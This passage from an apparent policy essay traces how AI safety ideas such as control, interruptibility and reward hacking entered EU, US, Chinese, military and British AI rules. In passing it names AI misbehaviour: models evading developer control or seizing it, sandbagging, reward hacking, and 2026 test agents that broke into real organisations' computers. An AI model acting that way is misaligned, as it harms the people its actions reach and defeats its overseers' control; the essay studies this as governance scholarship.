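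| Bletchley and the EU code | Alignment, loss of control | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Broadened to losing any one of three abilities over a model | Reuse of technical terms; shared personnel | Article 55 binding and enforceable; code voluntary |
| China's frameworks | Loss of control | AI might try "to seize control from humans" | Joined to an older slogan about foreign suppliers | Shared personnel | Voluntary standards and guidelines |
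| Asilomar and the state laws | Human control, loss of control | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | A risk to disclose, if the possible harm is large enough | Explicit citation, late in the process | Binding in California; in New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
| US federal policy | Alignment, evasion of control | Companies monitor their models' alignment | Control became a company's internal controls | Similarity and timing | Voluntary since January 2025 |

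The best evidence of research influence comes from the 2016 report, which had no legal effect. Officials could paste a paragraph from a paper into it because nobody would have to obey the report. Committees, lawyers and lobbyists all rewrite a bill, so little of a researcher's wording is likely to be left when it becomes law.

The evidence that governments influenced one another is much stronger than the evidence that experts influenced them, partly because governments publish their texts but experts' private advice to ministers is not published. Any comparison based on documents will therefore tend to overrate copying between governments and underrate expert advice.

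### Four explanations

Expert networks may have brought the ideas into government texts. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is the best evidence for this. Yoshua Bengio led a summary of the science for governments and then chaired one of the code's drafting groups, and the chapter uses terms such as "sandbagging" that few people outside the field would know. Japan fits this explanation least well, because the ministry's experts proposed controllability in 2016 with no known help from safety researchers. Ten years later, a researcher who works on controllability sat on the ministry's panel, but the ministries still did not change the wording.

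Governments also copied one another. New York and Illinois adopted California's definition of evading control unchanged, and New York also copied a remark about wildfires. Harrison found looser copying between the EU and the United States. Copying explains China's case least well, because TC260 probably got its takeover scenario from abroad but took its wording on human control from Chinese documents. Copying also can't explain why legislators chose some provisions and not others. All three states had access to the text of SB 1047, and Illinois revived the bill's audits, but none of them revived its shutdown rule.

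Another possible explanation is that ideas survived when they fitted existing legal categories. Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act are the best example, with a stop button familiar from machinery law and an assessment method the EU already used for toys and lifts. Loss of control is harder to explain this way. It fitted no older law, yet duties covering it already apply in the EU and California. The human oversight duty fitted existing law much better but does not yet apply to anyone.

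The remaining explanation is that companies accepted rules they already followed. California's SB 53 is the best evidence for this, since the legislature wrote that large developers had already established the practice, and Anthropic backed the bill partly on those grounds. The explanation fits the EU's high-risk duties least well, because most of the companies they cover, in fields such as hiring and medical devices, had never made similar promises.

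The last two explanations seem to matter at different stages. Articles 14 and 15 passed the legislature more easily because they fit an existing category, but the duties then had to wait for technical standards that nobody had written. Article 55 and SB 53 had weaker legal precedents, but their drafters could copy a procedure from the safety frameworks that companies had been publishing since 2023. Those frameworks also gave companies less reason to ask for a delay.

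This rests on three laws, and two of them are not independent, because the EU code and SB 53 draw on the same company frameworks. Acceptance by companies is also not enough for principles to become law, since American developers made voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2026 and Congress has turned neither set into a statute.

### How much influence do safety researchers have?

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, give the fullest account of the researchers as a group. They describe an epistemic community that grew out of several overlapping ones. Its members share an interest in AI safety, existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Ahmed and colleagues trace how the community develops and spreads its ideas through web forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress,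 research papers and prize competitions.

Careers advice is probably the most important of these for governments. A graduate who is persuaded on a forum that AI policy is the most useful job she could do may be advising a senator five years later. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was paying for a fellowship that placed AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes the culture that Ahmed and colleagues studied as driving much of today's research and policymaking.

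The claim about policymaking looks overstated. The channels that Ahmed and colleagues describe spread ideas within the field, and a job in a senator's office shows only that someone had the opportunity to influence policy. The community has also lost some large fights. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The reporting duty Biden imposed lasted less than fifteen months, and both Britain and the United States removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

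Critics have a stronger case on agenda-setting. The final EU code, for example, made loss of control, but not discrimination, a mandatory risk. Researchers seem to have influenced what governments worry about more than what they require.

Experts are also hard to separate from companies. Dario Amodei, first author of the paper that introduced the White House to reward hacking, now runs Anthropic. Jack Clark, who wrote with him about the boat-racing program and sat in the OECD's expert group, is another of its founders. When Anthropic supported SB 53, the company was accepting a rule it already followed, and these two safety researchers were getting part of what they had wanted for years.

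### Ideas that did not travel

All eight cases come from looking for ideas that had left traces in government texts, so we can't use them to estimate how often research ideas fail to reach those texts. A fairer sample starts from the researchers' own lists. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark named four topics in 2015. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" named five problems in 2016, and Nick Bostrom recommended four topics to the White House that summer. Two of Bostrom's topics were already on the "Concrete Problems" list, so the three lists contain eleven different ideas.

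| Idea | Furthest point reached in the eight cases |
|---|---|
| Security | Binding: EU developers must protect their most capable models against theft |
| Control | Binding: California developers must plan for models that evade control |
| Verification | Binding, in a changed sense: conformity assessment in the EU, outside audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Validity | Mostly voluntary texts, such as Japan's 2017 guidelines |
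| Interruptibility | A stop button in the AI Act, without the point about incentives |
| Distributional shift | Not named in a rule; general duties of robustness cover part of it |
| Reward hacking | Research agendas, and an anecdote in a California committee's analysis |
| Value learning | Research agendas |
| Scalable oversight, safe exploration, negative side effects | Quoted in the 2016 White House report |

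The three ideas marked as binding all come from the 2015 list, which used words that engineers already knew. Only security and control kept roughly their original meaning. None of the seven ideas from the other two lists, which mostly concern how machines learn, has become a legal duty under its own name. This supports the explanation about existing categories, with the small change that it seems to help if an idea is familiar to engineers as well as lawyers.

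Legislators have had little need for the concept of safe exploration, which concerns how a system, such as a robot learning to mop, can try new actions without causing harm. They have a cruder remedy: keeping an unfinished system away from the public. This works even if they know nothing about how the system explores.

In 2026, misconfigured tests left some AI agents connected to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' computers. This was close to a worry researchers described in 2016, though not an exact match, because the agents were completing tasks rather than learning by trial and error. Officials called the problem "loss of control", so some ideas that appear not to have reached government may have done so under another name.

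Value learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour, poses a more basic problem. A legislator would have to decide whose behaviour the system should learn from, and an inspector would have no list of correct values to check the result against. China's TC260 avoided this problem by asking for "alignment algorithms" that keep a model within values the state has already chosen, so the model doesn't have to infer them.

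### How common is human control?

Large document surveys are another check on the choice of cases. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) sorted the contents of 84 documents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, and justice and fairness in 68. Human control was not one of the eleven principles. The nearest, freedom and autonomy, appeared in 34 documents.

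Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) treated human control as a separate theme in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* and found it in 69 percent of 36 documents, which tied it for last among their eight themes. Every document addressed fairness, and 97 percent addressed privacy.

The 69 percent also covers very different kinds of human control. Fjeld and colleagues divided the theme into human review of automated decisions, the ability to opt out of them, and a general category for everything else. The theme would include both a bank that lets a refused applicant appeal to a member of staff and a laboratory that promises to shut down a model it cannot control. Safety researchers were asking for something much closer to the laboratory's promise. Some groups also copied from others' documents, as the G20 did from the OECD's, so the count exaggerates how many groups arrived at the idea separately.

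*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023), a newer and larger survey, reviewed 200 documents and again ranked transparency first. It does not settle the matter because its closest category to human control, "human-centeredness/alignment", concerns whether AI serves human values, not necessarily whether anyone can stop it.

Some officials have begun to ask for more than a mention of human control. In September 2026 the British Parliament's human rights committee warned that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) adds that a reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available, and he proposes controllability, authority and contestability as tests. Crick is chief scientific adviser to a British government department but was writing in a personal capacity. If surveys counted only texts that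 meet his tests, their figures for human control would probably be much lower.

### A test on military AI

Military AI is not among the eight cases, so it can test explanations drawn from them. In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI. The last, "governable", called for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The OECD adopted its similar clause four years later.

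Copying explains the next steps well. NATO adopted a principle of "governability" in October 2021, and the United States launched a Political Declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy in November 2023. Both repeat the department's phrase about "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences", followed by the ability to disengage or deactivate systems. More than fifty states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, though not China or Russia. Britain had meanwhile written its own five principles, which do not include "governable". The UK government's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* made those principles mandatory for its defence ministry.

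Concepts that fit categories governments already use also tend to be adopted. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required verification and validation years before the safety researchers' lists appeared. It also called for systems robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". This fear of an enemy taking over the weapon is closer to the Chinese worry about foreign suppliers than to the worry that a machine will resist its operators.

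The evidence for expert influence is weak. A board of technology executives and scientists drafted the 2020 principles, but nothing ties "governable" to safety research. The explanation about companies fails altogether, because the principles bind the buyer. In early 2026 the request for limits came from a company, Anthropic, which asked that its Claude model not make lethal decisions or carry out mass domestic surveillance. Chesterman describes the public quarrel with the department that followed.

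The principles became binding inside the Pentagon when a 2023 revision of the weapons directive required AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. The department can enforce a directive on its own staff. The principles have not become binding internationally. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN arms convention since 2014, and an expert group has met every year since 2017, but there is no treaty. Chesterman reports that the talks have stalled partly over what "meaningful human control" means, and that the states most able to use such weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments.

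None of the four explanations predicts that failure, since the idea suited existing military practice and dozens of governments had endorsed nearly the same wording. The explanations drawn from the eight cases work best where one institution can bind everyone concerned, as a parliament can bind a company that objects. In treaty talks, no one can bind Russia or the United States without their consent.

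### Does soft law lead to hard law or replace it?

Chesterman sees some advantage in starting with soft law. Human rights norms developed in the twentieth century partly because governments deliberately began with shallow commitments that many states could join. The EU's ethics guidelines, the Bletchley Declaration and the companies' safety frameworks all contributed to binding law within about six years.

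Clarke, who consolidated many earlier documents into fifty principles for responsible AI, suspects the opposite motive, writing that industry associations "wish to hold off formal regulation". His examples include FLI, apparently the Future of Life Institute, which later supported SB 53. Either he misjudged that group or its aims changed. Both possibilities suggest that the motives behind a voluntary text are a poor guide to what happens next.

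The White House accord of September 2026 is the most likely case of a voluntary text replacing a law. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord means the United States "will stick to a self-regulatory framework". Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes it for that reason in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, though he thinks it leaves questions open. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that demands for tighter rules were growing when the accord was signed. A voluntary text would be most useful at such a time to someone trying to avoid a law.

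But the administration had been fighting state AI laws since December 2025, nine months before the accord, so the accord cannot have caused that opposition. If a legislature dropped a bill and cited the voluntary text as its reason, that would be good evidence that the text had replaced legislation, but no such case is known.

The next Congress may provide a clear case of soft law replacing hard law. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, expects new debates on AI safety in that Congress, which Democrats will lead. Bill Gates has already asked it for a standalone AI regulator. Soft law will have replaced hard law if opponents defeat a federal bill in 2027 by arguing that the accord makes it unnecessary.

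In the cases where principles became law, somebody already had a bill or a plan to legislate. The European Commission was considering legislation when its experts wrote the guidelines. EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act at the time of the Bletchley summit, and Senator Wiener was looking for a bill the governor would sign. Japan's ministries and the Trump White House, by contrast, issued voluntary texts because they preferred them to binding rules. Whether a legislator wants a rule seems to matter more than anything in the voluntary text.

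### The Dumfries House Principles

There is no bill to which the newest set of AI principles could be attached. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions of international affairs, published ten principles that grew out of a meeting between King Charles III and AI leaders in September. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended, and that Ditchley developed the text in confidential talks with participants.

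According to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), one of the principles is "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". The Associated Press story in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) paraphrases this as humans always being in control of the technology. These are different demands, because a company that can't stop its model can still be accountable for it by paying for the damage. Within hours of publication, the paraphrase had shifted the principle's meaning in the direction safety researchers would prefer.

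None of the ten headings mentions shutdown, verification or control. Those ideas appear in an accompanying comment by John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, who calls for "testing, verifying, and monitoring systems" and for people equipped to intervene when something goes wrong (Ditchley Foundation, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). The most concrete provision Thesis9 describes is a chance to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the gravest decisions about health, justice, education or security. European data protection law already gives people something similar for certain automated decisions.

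Expert networks had a chance to shape these principles too, because Ditchley had already worked with leading AI researchers in 2023, when it held a discussion with them and Chinese participants to prepare for the Bletchley summit. But the companies helped to write the principles, and nothing in the headings would require them to change a product. The principles score zero for obligation and delegation and close to zero for precision on the scales of Abbott and colleagues. Ditchley states that it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

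Thesis9 argues that critics could still quote the principles back at a company that ignores them. That would work better if it were clear who had agreed to them. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, but Ditchley's announcement names companies whose people took part and does not mention signatures. OpenAI would find the principles hard to disown because it has publicly welcomed them, but a company that only sent someone to the meetings could say it never agreed to them.

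Stuart Russell welcomed the principles but, Thesis9 reports, told the BBC that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency, which begins in January 2027. Leaders would endorse it at their Manchester summit in November 2027, although Burnham has warned that waiting until then would be too slow. G20 declarations are not legally binding either.
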